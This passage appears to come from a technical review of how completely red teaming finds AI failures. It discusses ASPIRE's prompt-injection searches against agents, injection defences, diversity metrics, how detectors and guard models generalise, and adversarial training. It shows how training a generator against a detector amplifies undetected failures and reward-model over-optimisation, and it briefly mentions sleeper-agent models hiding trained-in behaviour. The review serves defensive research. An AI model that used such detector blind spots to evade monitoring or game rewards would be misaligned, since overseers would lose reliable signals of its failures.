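He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, count kinds differently. For them, a unique vulnerability is a combination of a harmful consequence, an attack method and a place where the attack enters, such as an e-mail or a calendar entry. Their system, ASPIRE, maps how information could travel through an agent from an outside source to a harmful action. One part of the system explores untested routes on this map, and another exploits promising ones by repairing near misses and varying attacks that have worked. He and colleagues tested each part alone and both together:

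| Search | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploring only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploiting alone had a higher success rate than exploring alone but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. An evaluator who chose between them by success rate would therefore pick the method that misses far more of the agent's weaknesses.

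ASPIRE also benefited from being able to choose the user's request, the entry point and the consequence of an attack, as well as its text. Two earlier attackers, which only improved the text of an attack for fixed tasks, succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests on the same target. Someone who saw only those results could easily have concluded that the agent was safe.

He et al. also ran ASPIRE against three defences. Spotlighting marks outside text so the agent can recognise it, PI-Guard is a classifier trained to detect injections, and MELON detects actions that don't depend on the user's task. The last column gives the reductions Damianakis and Psounis report from the same study.

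| Defence | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | – |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 7.3% |
| MELON | 51.0% | 18.8% |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 12.5% |

PI-Guard reduced the attack success rate most. MELON barely changed it but removed the most vulnerabilities, so MELON would look almost useless if judged by success rate alone. None of the three defenses reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

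The 96 vulnerabilities may have far fewer than 96 causes. If the same attack works through both an e-mail and a calendar entry, ASPIRE counts two vulnerabilities, although one fix might remove both.

A count of kinds also ignores how evenly the successes are spread. He and colleagues measure this with normalised entropy. If a share $p_k$ of the vulnerabilities falls in category $k$, out of $K$ categories, the score is

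$$H = \frac{-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln K}$$

Normalized entropy is 0 when all the failures fall in one category and 1 when they are spread evenly over all of them. Suppose there are ten categories, and one attacker finds 91 failures in the first and one in each of the others. Its coverage is 100%, but its entropy is 0.22. Another attacker finds 20 failures in each of five categories, so its coverage is 50% and its entropy is 0.70. The first attacker gives a detector examples from all ten categories, but perhaps too few to learn from in nine of them.

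The measured diversity also depends on what the categories describe. When ASPIRE ran on a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, its entropy across attack methods was 0.77, almost the same as with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but its entropy across consequences fell from 0.90 to 0.59. The attacker still used varied methods, but mostly to cause the same few harms.

### Measuring variety without a taxonomy

Embedding distance measures how varied attacks are without requiring a list of attack types. An encoder model turns each attack into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The measure is the average distance between pairs of vectors. Damianakis and Psounis first replaced each attack's goal with a placeholder, because copies of one attack with different goals would otherwise get different vectors.

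They also used the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct attacks. For $k$ attacks, it starts from a table of the similarity between every pair, divided by $k$. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of this table, which show how the attacks divide into independent directions, the score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

A set of 100 identical attacks scores 1, and a set of 100 completely dissimilar attacks scores 100. A set with 50 copies each of two completely dissimilar attacks has two eigenvalues of ½ and scores 2.

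Embedding-based diversity measures can detect differences between attacks that no taxonomy lists, but they don't show whether those differences matter. Polite and rude versions of the same attack may be far apart in the embedding space, while attacks that exploit different weaknesses may be close together. The results also depend on the encoder. In a comparison of 98 successful attacks each from AutoPI and PIMiner, both had a Vendi score of 9.7 under one encoder, but PIMiner scored higher under another.

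Taxonomy coverage can overstate how varied an attacker is, because a single text can count toward several techniques. The fixed AgentDojo template covers five techniques, even though all its successes share the same wording and its Vendi score is 1. In a smaller test with eight successes per attacker, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques on average and AutoPI covered 8.8, largely because each PIMiner attack combined about five techniques. AutoPI's attacks were slightly more varied than PIMiner's when measured by embedding distance.

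Neither measure compares the failures the attacker found with all the failures that exist. People who evaluate image generators make this kind of comparison with precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. A generator that repeatedly draws one realistic face has high precision and almost no recall. For an attacker, precision would be the share of its attacks that cause genuine failures, and recall would be the share of all genuine failures that resemble one it found.

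A detector's developers need to know recall, the share of all failures that a search finds, but measuring it requires a representative sample of all failures, which nobody has. They can only compare one search with another. PIMiner, CtH and AutoDojo together succeeded with 28 of the 34 techniques in PIAtlas, and the taxonomy version of AutoPI succeeded with 25 of those 28, a recall of 89%. AutoPI succeeded with 31 techniques in total, and the other three together succeeded with 25 of them, or 81%. These figures leave out any technique that all four attackers missed, and estimating how many such techniques exist requires further statistical assumptions.

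### What a taxonomy cannot count

The four attackers together succeeded with every technique in PIAtlas, but that result covers only the techniques somebody has listed. Before an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of injections, a list of known attacks could not have included that class, so an attacker could have scored 100% without finding it. Scores can also fall as researchers add to the list. If PIAtlas grew from 34 techniques to 44, and AutoPI had succeeded with none of the new ones, its coverage would drop from 91% to 70% without any change in its attacks.

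PIAtlas also leaves out the attacker's goal and where the text enters, both of which ASPIRE varies. Damianakis and Psounis tested text only, so their coverage figures don't apply to attacks hidden in images. GPT-Red trained on some image attacks, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it trained less on those, on attacks spread over several turns and on jailbreaks.

Combinations are a larger problem because the 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 groups of three. AutoPI needs about 0.6 seconds per attempt on one GPU, so trying every pair once would take about 1.4 hours per scenario, and trying every group of three would take more than 60 hours. Trying every group of three in all 949 scenarios would take nearly seven years on one GPU.

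AutoPI tries only one sub-technique at a time, although real attacks often combine several. In an earlier collection of attack templates, the typical template used three techniques from two classes. Two techniques that fail separately may succeed together, and AutoPI would miss that combination.

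## Does training on the failures found protect against the others?

Red teams and automated attackers find only some of the ways a system can fail. Developers who train a detector on those failures hope it will catch the others too. They can test this by leaving a known kind of failure out of the training data and checking whether the detector still catches it.

### Leaving one kind out of training

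The test has four steps:

1. Sort the known failures into kinds.
2. Remove every example of one kind from the training data.
3. Train the detector on the rest and measure how much of the missing kind it catches.
4. Repeat with each kind in turn.

Ordinary testing splits the examples at random instead, so every kind appears in both the training data and the test. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), which compares detectors of attacks on AI agents, uses both methods. It treats the random split as measuring how well a detector fits the data, and calls the result when a whole attack family is left out of training "the deployment-relevant number". When it leaves out a family, it also leaves out harmless activity from the same computers, because a detector could otherwise score well by recognising the computer.

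Testing on a random split and testing on a held-out dataset can give very different results. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 when Fomin held out one dataset at a time. For probes on three other models, the AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

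Results varied widely between datasets, which the 0.912 figure doesn't show. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts. The probe caught 99% of InjecAgent, which consists of instructions hidden in tool results, when that dataset was left out of training. It caught 91%, 79%, 71% and 56% of four others, and 43% of HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests. If each dataset counts as one kind of malicious prompt, the probe reliably detected one kind in six, and its worst-case coverage was 43%. It also flagged about 7% of harmless prompts. A probe on a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of the InjecAgent prompts, so a kind left out of training may be detected on one model but missed on another.

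One possible cause of the gap is the way researchers assemble the data. Five of the datasets contain only harmless prompts, so a probe can score well by learning that anything formatted like an office e-mail is harmless. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right up to 97% of the time. But deleting the 14 features that looked most like such shortcuts barely changed the results, and Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the directions in the activations that best identify a dataset raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset missing from training but lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent, perhaps because those directions also carry information about attacks. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

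Datasets correspond only roughly to kinds of failure. Two datasets may contain the same attacks in different formats, or they may share a format but contain different attacks. To find out why protection carries over from some kinds of failure but not others, researchers need data sorted by kind.

### How far examples of one kind carry

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, sorted data in this way for probes that monitor three concepts. The study has fourteen evaluation sets, and each set counts as one kind:

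- **High-stakes situations** (four sets): chatbot conversations, medical records, doctor–patient dialogues, and transcripts of a model using tools.
- **Replies that could harm a person** (four sets): two sets of everyday and AI-related dilemmas, a set that contrasts harmful replies with refusals, and a set of chatbot conversations.
- **Replies that follow the user's instruction** (six sets): each set contrasts good replies with one type of failure. The failures are refusing for no reason, substituting a biased or distorted answer (two sets), contradicting a supplied document, and answering an earlier question again (two sets).

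Checkervarty trained probes on 2 to 590 conversations written by four language models, then repeated the main comparisons with real conversations from the same sources as the evaluation sets. The main results use activations from Gemma-3-27B, an open model.

For each set, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the AUROC that a probe reaches with $n$ training examples:

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}}$$

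Here $L$ is the starting level, $U$ is the level the curve approaches, and $k$ sets its steepness. The half-gain size, $m$, is the number of examples that gives half the total improvement. If a probe improves from 0.5 to 0.9, $m$ is the number of examples it needs to reach 0.7.

Three measures then show how much the other kinds help with a given kind:

- **Substitution, $R$**, is the half-gain size with a mixture of all the kinds, divided by the half-gain size with the set's own kind alone. If $R$ is 1, an example of any kind is as useful as one of the right kind. If the other kinds are useless, $R$ equals the number of kinds in the mixture.
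- **Gain without its own kind, $G$**, is the improvement from the mixture after removing that kind, as a share of the improvement from the full mixture.
- **Transfer, $T$**, is the AUROC of a probe that trains on one kind alone, tested on the others. A score of 0.5 is chance.

The table gives medians for generated conversations, with those for real conversations in brackets.

| Measure | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
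|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, own kind only | 7 (12) | 7 (9) | 11 (17) |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 (16) | 18 (20) | 117 (75) |
| Substitution, $R$ | 1.2 (1.5) | 2.1 (2.5) | 5.3 (4.7) |
| Gain without its own kind, $G$ | 95% (95%) | 90% (76%) | 67% (51%) |
| Transfer, $T$ | 0.98 (0.87) | 0.86 (0.75) | 0.80 (0.59) |

For any concept, a probe learns a single kind from about a dozen examples, but the concepts differ in how much those examples help with other kinds. With mixed examples, the instruction probes needed about ten times as many as the other two groups, but with examples of the right kind they needed only 1.6 times as many. Checkervarty concludes that the amount of data a probe needs depends mostly on the concept, not on the difficulty of each kind. The concepts ranked in the same order with real conversations. The instruction probes also needed the most data with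 four different generators and, where they learned the concept at all, on three smaller models.

It's not obvious in advance which concepts will transfer well. The high-stakes sets look as different from one another as the instruction sets do, and the average directions that separate good from bad examples in the model's activations are about as unrelated. One possible reason the high-stakes sets transfer better is that danger to someone's health or money has something in common across settings, whereas a reply can fail to follow an instruction in ways that share very little.

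Transfer was lower on real conversations than on generated ones for all three concepts. For instruction-following it was 0.59, not much better than guessing. A single model wrote all the kinds of failure in each generated set, which may have made them more alike than real ones. Developers who test transfer only on synthetic failures will probably overestimate how well their detector handles real ones.

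Transfer can also work in only one direction. A probe trained on real examples of needless refusal performed close to chance on the other instruction failures, but probes trained on those other failures achieved 85% of the usual gain on refusals.

Checkervarty suggests estimating $R$ from transfer, with $K$ as the number of kinds:

$$\hat{R} = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

For instruction-following on real conversations, $K$ is 6 and $T$ is 0.59, which gives an estimate of 5.1, close to the measured value of 4.7. The estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 real sets and 8 of 13 generated ones. The estimate helps a developer decide how many examples to collect for each concept. But within a concept, transfer did not predict which sets would need the most data, so it is a poor guide to which kind missing from the training data the detector will fail on.

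Red teaming helped less than one might expect. Ten rounds of automated attacks raised the average AUROC by 0.12 for instruction-following, 0.05 for high-stakes situations and less than 0.01 for harmful replies. None of the resulting probes beat the best one trained on conversations that a model wrote on request, without red teaming. For three of the four generators, describing the six kinds of instruction failure in the request raised AUROC by 0.14 to 0.18. But Checkervarty wrote those descriptions knowing how the evaluation sets were built, and people can't write such descriptions for failures they haven't thought of.

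### Detectors that transfer well, and guards that don't

Some detectors pass the leave-one-out test almost perfectly. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. After training on three of four attack families, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the fourth, with no false alarms. The training may transfer so well because all four families have the same goal. But the harmless prompts in the test came from the same pool as those in training, so the test doesn't measure false alarms on unfamiliar harmless prompts.

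A detector can even be trained without examples of attacks. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes LoD, which learns from plainly worded harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. Its average AUROC on six types of jailbreak was between 0.97 and 0.98 for each of three models, and about as high when the harmful requests came from a different source. LoD seems to recognise the harmful intent that a disguised request shares with a plain one.

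Publicly released guard models did much worse on unfamiliar prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The smallest drop among the ten was from 56.2% to 49.7%.

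Scores on the two sets of prompts are not directly comparable, because at least 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were. A guard that let everything through would have scored about 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. This difference doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, since its overall scores imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

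The new prompts may have been harder as well as unfamiliar. Young wrote them to sound like ordinary business or research questions. One, which many people would consider harmless, asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Young also suspects, but cannot prove, that the guards were trained on some of the public prompts. The results show that a high score on public tests is a poor guide to performance on new prompts, but they don't show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity alone.

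### When the training attacks are too much alike

Training on more attacks may even make a defender worse at resisting others. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) in which attacks from one unfamiliar family succeeded more often after adversarial training.

He, Wang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to resist prompt injections while using tools. They used a set of fixed attack templates and added attacks from RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. RL-Hammer's attacks clustered on two templates. Training reduced the success rate of attacks like those in the training data, but the success rate of an unseen family of attacks, InjecAgent, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They conclude that the model had learned narrow rules tied to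 the two templates.

The evidence that training caused harm is weak. The whole test had 420 attacked cases, and even if all of them belonged to this family, a rise of five points would be only about 1.6 standard errors. The figures also appear to compare the model before and after all its adversarial training, so they don't isolate the effect of RL-Hammer's attacks. Across all the unseen families of fixed attacks, the attacks' average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. An attacker that revised its attacks in response to the model succeeded in 40.0% of cases, down from 57.5%. Training therefore helped on average, although for at least one family of attacks it may have had no effect or made the model more vulnerable.

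A similar problem appeared in a much larger model, Claude Opus 5.5. Damianakis and Psounis report that after Anthropic trained it to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted nearly all the direct injections from the attacker it had trained against, but far fewer of the held-out indirect ones. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, found that adversarial training can also teach a model to hide a behaviour its developers trained into it, rather than lose it.

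He, Wang and colleagues got much better results by training the model to reason, before each action, about whether the action followed from the user's request. An attacker can reword an injection endlessly but cannot change that request. With this reasoning added, the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attacker's fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. The training included no new kinds of attack, so the gain came from a rule that covers more kinds.

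### Covering skills instead of attacks

Training on known attacks can also generalise further if new attacks reuse parts of old ones. Dabas and colleagues make this argument about jailbreaks in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. As Sood, Gungor and Rosing summarise it in *COPA* (2026), many apparently new attacks recombine existing patterns, called skills. With 50 skills, there are 19,600 ways to combine three of them, and a defender that had learned all 50 might handle most of those combinations without training on each one. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Dabas and colleagues found that covering more skills made models more robust to unseen jailbreaks, even with the same number of training examples.

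This partly answers the earlier argument that no detector can do better than chance on unrelated kinds of failure. Attacks that share skills are related, so learning about some gives evidence about the others. The argument still applies to an attack that uses an entirely new skill.

He, Wang and colleagues used the idea to make an attacker more varied. A language model writes a short description of the strategy behind each attack. An algorithm then looks for a small set of building blocks that can approximate each description by adding a few blocks together. An attack earns extra reward when the existing blocks approximate its description poorly, so rewording an old attack earns little extra.

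To test this, they trained a new defender on the attacks from each of five successive phases, then attacked each defender with ChatInject, a family absent from training. Without the extra reward, ChatInject's success rate rose from 20% against the first phase's defender to 25% against the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. That drop is large mainly because the first defender in that run did so badly. The two final defenders differed by only five points, which is modest evidence that variety helped.

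### Go programs that kept losing

The board game Go is a more favourable test because the rules limit what an attacker can do and the best programs play far better than any person. But in 2022 researchers found that a weak opponent could beat KataGo, a leading open-source program, with a "cyclic" attack. The attacker leads KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the group. Human amateurs can easily learn to defend against this attack.

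In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the weakness with nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo.

KataGo learned to beat each attacker it trained against more than 95% of the time when it searched enough positions before each move. The final version also beat all the earlier attackers. But the last attacker, trained after KataGo's final round of training, won 42% of its games even when KataGo searched very deeply. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the computing used to train KataGo, won 81% of its games when KataGo searched less deeply but still enough for superhuman play. It won only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much, so the training did make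 some attacks harder.

Nearly all the successful attacks were still cyclic. They differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which make little difference to a human defender. Learning from one cyclic attack helps a person defend against the rest, but for KataGo they seem to be many different kinds of attack. A developer who groups attacks by how similar they look to people can therefore overestimate a detector's coverage.

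KataGo's developer had tried a different remedy by adding hand-made positions from the cyclic attack to its training. This stopped the original attacker, but further training produced attackers that won again. One used an entirely different method, which led KataGo to give away two stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found that breaking the retrained KataGo took more computing than breaking the original, and suggested that much more adversarial training might eventually make attacks require too much computing to be practical. Tseng and colleagues identified finding attacks as the bottleneck, since it took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

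### Forgetting old failures

Training on new failures can also make a detector forget old ones. GAN discriminators are especially prone to this because they normally train only on the generator's current outputs. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, showed this with a simple example in which the real data formed eight clusters around a circle. The generator collapsed onto one small region, then moved to another once the discriminator learned to reject the first. By step 3,500 of training, the discriminator was accepting fakes from step 3,000 that the generator no longer produced. The generator could then return to regions it had left, and it went round the circle indefinitely.

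Unlike the forgetting at equilibrium, this forgetting happens without the generator ever matching the data. Thanh-Tung and Tran identify two causes. The discriminator's updates use no information about earlier fakes, and the current fakes can be so different from earlier ones that training the discriminator to reject them overwrites what it learned before.

The simplest remedy is replay, which means continuing to train on old failures. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) reports that giving the discriminator a memory of earlier fakes stopped the generator from returning to them and improved its images and text. Replay also explains why KataGo kept beating its old attackers, since its training data still included games from every earlier round. Red-team loops like that of Dinan and colleagues also use replay when they retrain on the new examples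 together with the old data.

As the collection grows, developers may not be able to replay all of it. Sood and colleagues therefore choose the examples that the model currently handles worst. They train a language model on nine types of prompt injection, one after another. Each stored example has an attack $x$, a safe response $y_s$ and an unsafe response $y_u$. The model's margin on that example is

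$$m = \log \pi(y_s \mid x) - \log \pi(y_u \mid x)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a response. A large positive margin means that it strongly prefers the safe response. The chance of replaying an example is proportional to $e^{-m/\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a constant. If $\eta$ is 1, an example with a margin of 0 comes up about 20 times as often as one with a margin of 3. Before each new stage, the system recalculates the margins, so an attack that the model has begun to forget becomes more likely to return.

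Backward transfer measures forgetting. It is the share of attacks of each type that the model resists at the end of training minus the share it resisted just after learning that type, averaged over all types but the last. A drop from 95% to 80% gives a backward transfer of −0.15. COPA scored 0.119 higher than the best competing defence, although both had the same chance to adapt at each stage. Fewer than 6% of attacks succeeded against COPA in each of three tests with unfamiliar attacks. In the hardest test, which used attacks found by an automated search, 25% succeeded against SecAlign, a competing defence, and 74% against an undefended model. These comparisons don't separate the effect of replay from that of COPA's other training methods.

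Another remedy is to keep a population of attackers and train against all of them. Suppose attackers A, B and C each exploit a different weakness, and fixing one weakness reopens another. A defender that trains only against the latest attacker can cycle through the same weaknesses, as the GAN did, but one that trains against all three has to fix every weakness at once. Tseng and colleagues consider such methods promising for Go because they may discover strategies like the cyclic attack on their own. A population of past attackers would not be enough, since KataGo retained what it had learned from every earlier attacker and still lost to new ones.

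## What happens to undetected failures when a generator is trained against the detector?

A coverage figure describes how a detector performs on the outputs of one generator at one time. Developers often then use the detector's score as part of the reward that trains the generator. This training changes what the generator produces, so the old figure can become wrong even though the detector has not changed.

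Suppose a story generator gains reward when readers find a sentence exciting and loses reward when a detector flags an injury. Plainly described injuries lose more reward than they gain, so the generator stops writing them. An injury that the detector misses gains the reward for excitement without the penalty, so whenever the generator happens to write one, training makes similar sentences more likely.

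Training can reinforce an undetected failure only after the generator produces it, but this is a weak safeguard. In the example with 1,000 kinds of failure, undetected failures make up 0.031% of outputs. The chance of at least one undetected failure among 10,000 outputs is $1-(1-0.00031)^{10{,}000}$, or about 95%, and reinforcement learning usually draws many more outputs than that.

### A small change in the generator is enough

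Researchers measure how far training has moved a generator with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If an output $x$ has probability $Q(x)$ before training and $P(x)$ afterwards, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as outputs that used to be rare become common.

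Let $q$ be the share of undetected failures before training and $\alpha$ their share afterwards. We can split the sum into undetected failures (group $A$) and everything else (group $B$):

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q} + \alpha D_A + (1-\alpha)D_B$$

Here $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the divergences within each group. They are never negative, and they are zero if training leaves the proportions within each group unchanged. The sum of the first two terms is therefore the smallest divergence that can raise the share from $q$ to $\alpha$. With $q = 0.00031$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this is 3.70 − 0.35, or about 3.35 nats. A divergence of about 8.1 nats would be enough to make every output an undetected failure.

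Better detectors raise this minimum only slowly:

| What the detector misses | Share of outputs before training | Nats to reach 1% of outputs | Nats to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 900 rarest kinds | 0.031% | 0.025 | 3.35 |
| The 527 rarest kinds | 0.010% | 0.036 | 3.91 |
| 5% of every kind | 0.005% | 0.043 | 4.26 |
| The single rarest kind | 0.000013% | 0.10 | 7.22 |

Reinforcement learning moves models much further than this. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared training methods for a small language model at divergences from 50 to over 200 nats. Even a limit of 10 nats, strict by comparison, would let the model switch completely to undetected failures.

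The method of optimisation matters as well as the divergence. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the generator writes $n$ outputs and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This produces a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, so best-of-77 produces about the same divergence as the shift to one half. But even if undetected failures outscored everything else, a sample of 77 would contain one only 2.3% of the time. Reaching one half would take a sample of about 2,260, which produces a divergence of 6.7 nats. The divergence is higher because best-of-$n$ also favours some acceptable outputs over others.

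### When the shift happens

These figures show how little change would be enough, but the change happens only if something favours the failing outputs. Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence. With reward $r(x)$, the best possible generator then has

$$P(x) \propto Q(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose undetected failures get $b$ more reward than acceptable outputs. Training to this optimum multiplies the odds of an undetected failure, relative to an acceptable output, by $e^{b/\beta}$. The odds start at about 1 to 3,260, so they become even when $b$ is 8.1 times $\beta$. Wolf and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001, so a $b$ of about 0.0008 would be enough, although a training run may stop well before the optimum.

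If the bonus $b$ is zero, the undetected failures stay at 0.031% while the detected ones disappear. The bonus can also be negative, for instance if undetected failures make the answer less useful. Penalising detected failures may discourage undetected ones too, because the same network produces both and may learn to avoid what they have in common. If the detector's misses are random, the generator has no pattern to learn. Training against a detector can therefore make a generator safer, but developers can't tell from the detector's coverage before training whether it will.

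*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as the sum of an output's true value and an error that can be any size. The error is heavy-tailed if very large values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Kwa et al. prove that when it is, a generator can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence while its outputs are no better than before.

For example, suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs. Raising their share to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats from the original distribution. Raising the share of errors above a million to 0.001% also adds at least 10, but requires only about 0.00015 nats.

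By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the KL penalty lets the true value grow without limit, provided that it has no upper bound. The two reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, but they doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice. A bounded reward rules out the extreme case but not the shift in the 1,000-kind example, which needs only a small, fixed bonus.

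They also found a case where the KL penalty would work well. A search program found strings of tokens that one reward model scored highly but the original generator was extremely unlikely to write. Using the best string in 1% of outputs would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. In the 1,000-kind example, undetected failures could reach 1% of outputs while adding only 0.025 nats. A KL penalty therefore protects better against outputs the original generator would almost never write than against failures it already produces occasionally.

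### Over-optimised reward models

The best measurements of this effect come from reward models, which are trained on people's preferences between responses to score a language model's output. A reward model is a detector in that a low score marks a response as bad. Over-optimisation occurs when further training of the language model raises this score but lowers the true quality of its responses.

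Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" models on its preferences, optimised responses for the proxy score, and checked them against the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were close to

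$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now constants fitted to the data. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation.

One of their questions asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a small proxy model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy model scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the gold score for this one recovered with much larger samples, but the average over many questions follows the curve.

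Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might usually be better in that data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation keeps making answers longer after this stops helping. Simple noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real on average, so the gold score would keep rising.

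In their experiments, increasing the KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence and had about the same effect as stopping training early. They also warn that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could change a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. The 3.35-nat calculation describes such a case.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and fit the reinforcement-learning curve to them.

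Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the true reward can rise by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget in nats, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the fraction of possible responses relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this limit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons increases the useful budget by only about 2.3 nats.

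They tested the formula with proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The results therefore support steeply diminishing returns much more strongly than they support the exact formula.

With 300,000 comparisons, the useful budget is at most about 13 nats. In the 1,000-kind example, 8.1 nats would be enough to turn every output into an undetected failure. The two models make different assumptions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a budget large enough to benefit from a reward model may be too large to prevent that shift.

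### Training reward models on their own failures

Developers can search for responses that fool a reward model and train it on them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated this with a method called Adv-RM:

1. Train an attacker by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low.
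2. Keep the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary response, and label the ordinary response as better.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, retrain the target from scratch, and attack it again.

The attack was first tried on three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's response higher than the ordinary one but human judges preferred the ordinary one.

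| Reward model | Attacks that succeeded | Example of a response it overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | Has no punctuation |

Training a generator for too long against the same reward models produced successful attacks only 18% to 24% of the time. The weaknesses differed between models, and attacks on one rarely worked on another.

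In a separate experiment, Bukharin and colleagues applied the whole procedure to a smaller reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Ordinary reinforcement learning against the resulting reward model improved the generator for two to three times as many steps as before.

The hardened model scored 84.0% on a standard test of reward models, compared with 83.3% for an ordinary one. These scores alone give no reason to expect such a difference in how well the two withstand optimisation.

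Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the final generator worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect the examples were too similar, as were those in some of the prompt-injection experiments. Their attacker also can't find a failure that both reward models score highly. The two rounds roughly tripled the computation needed for training.

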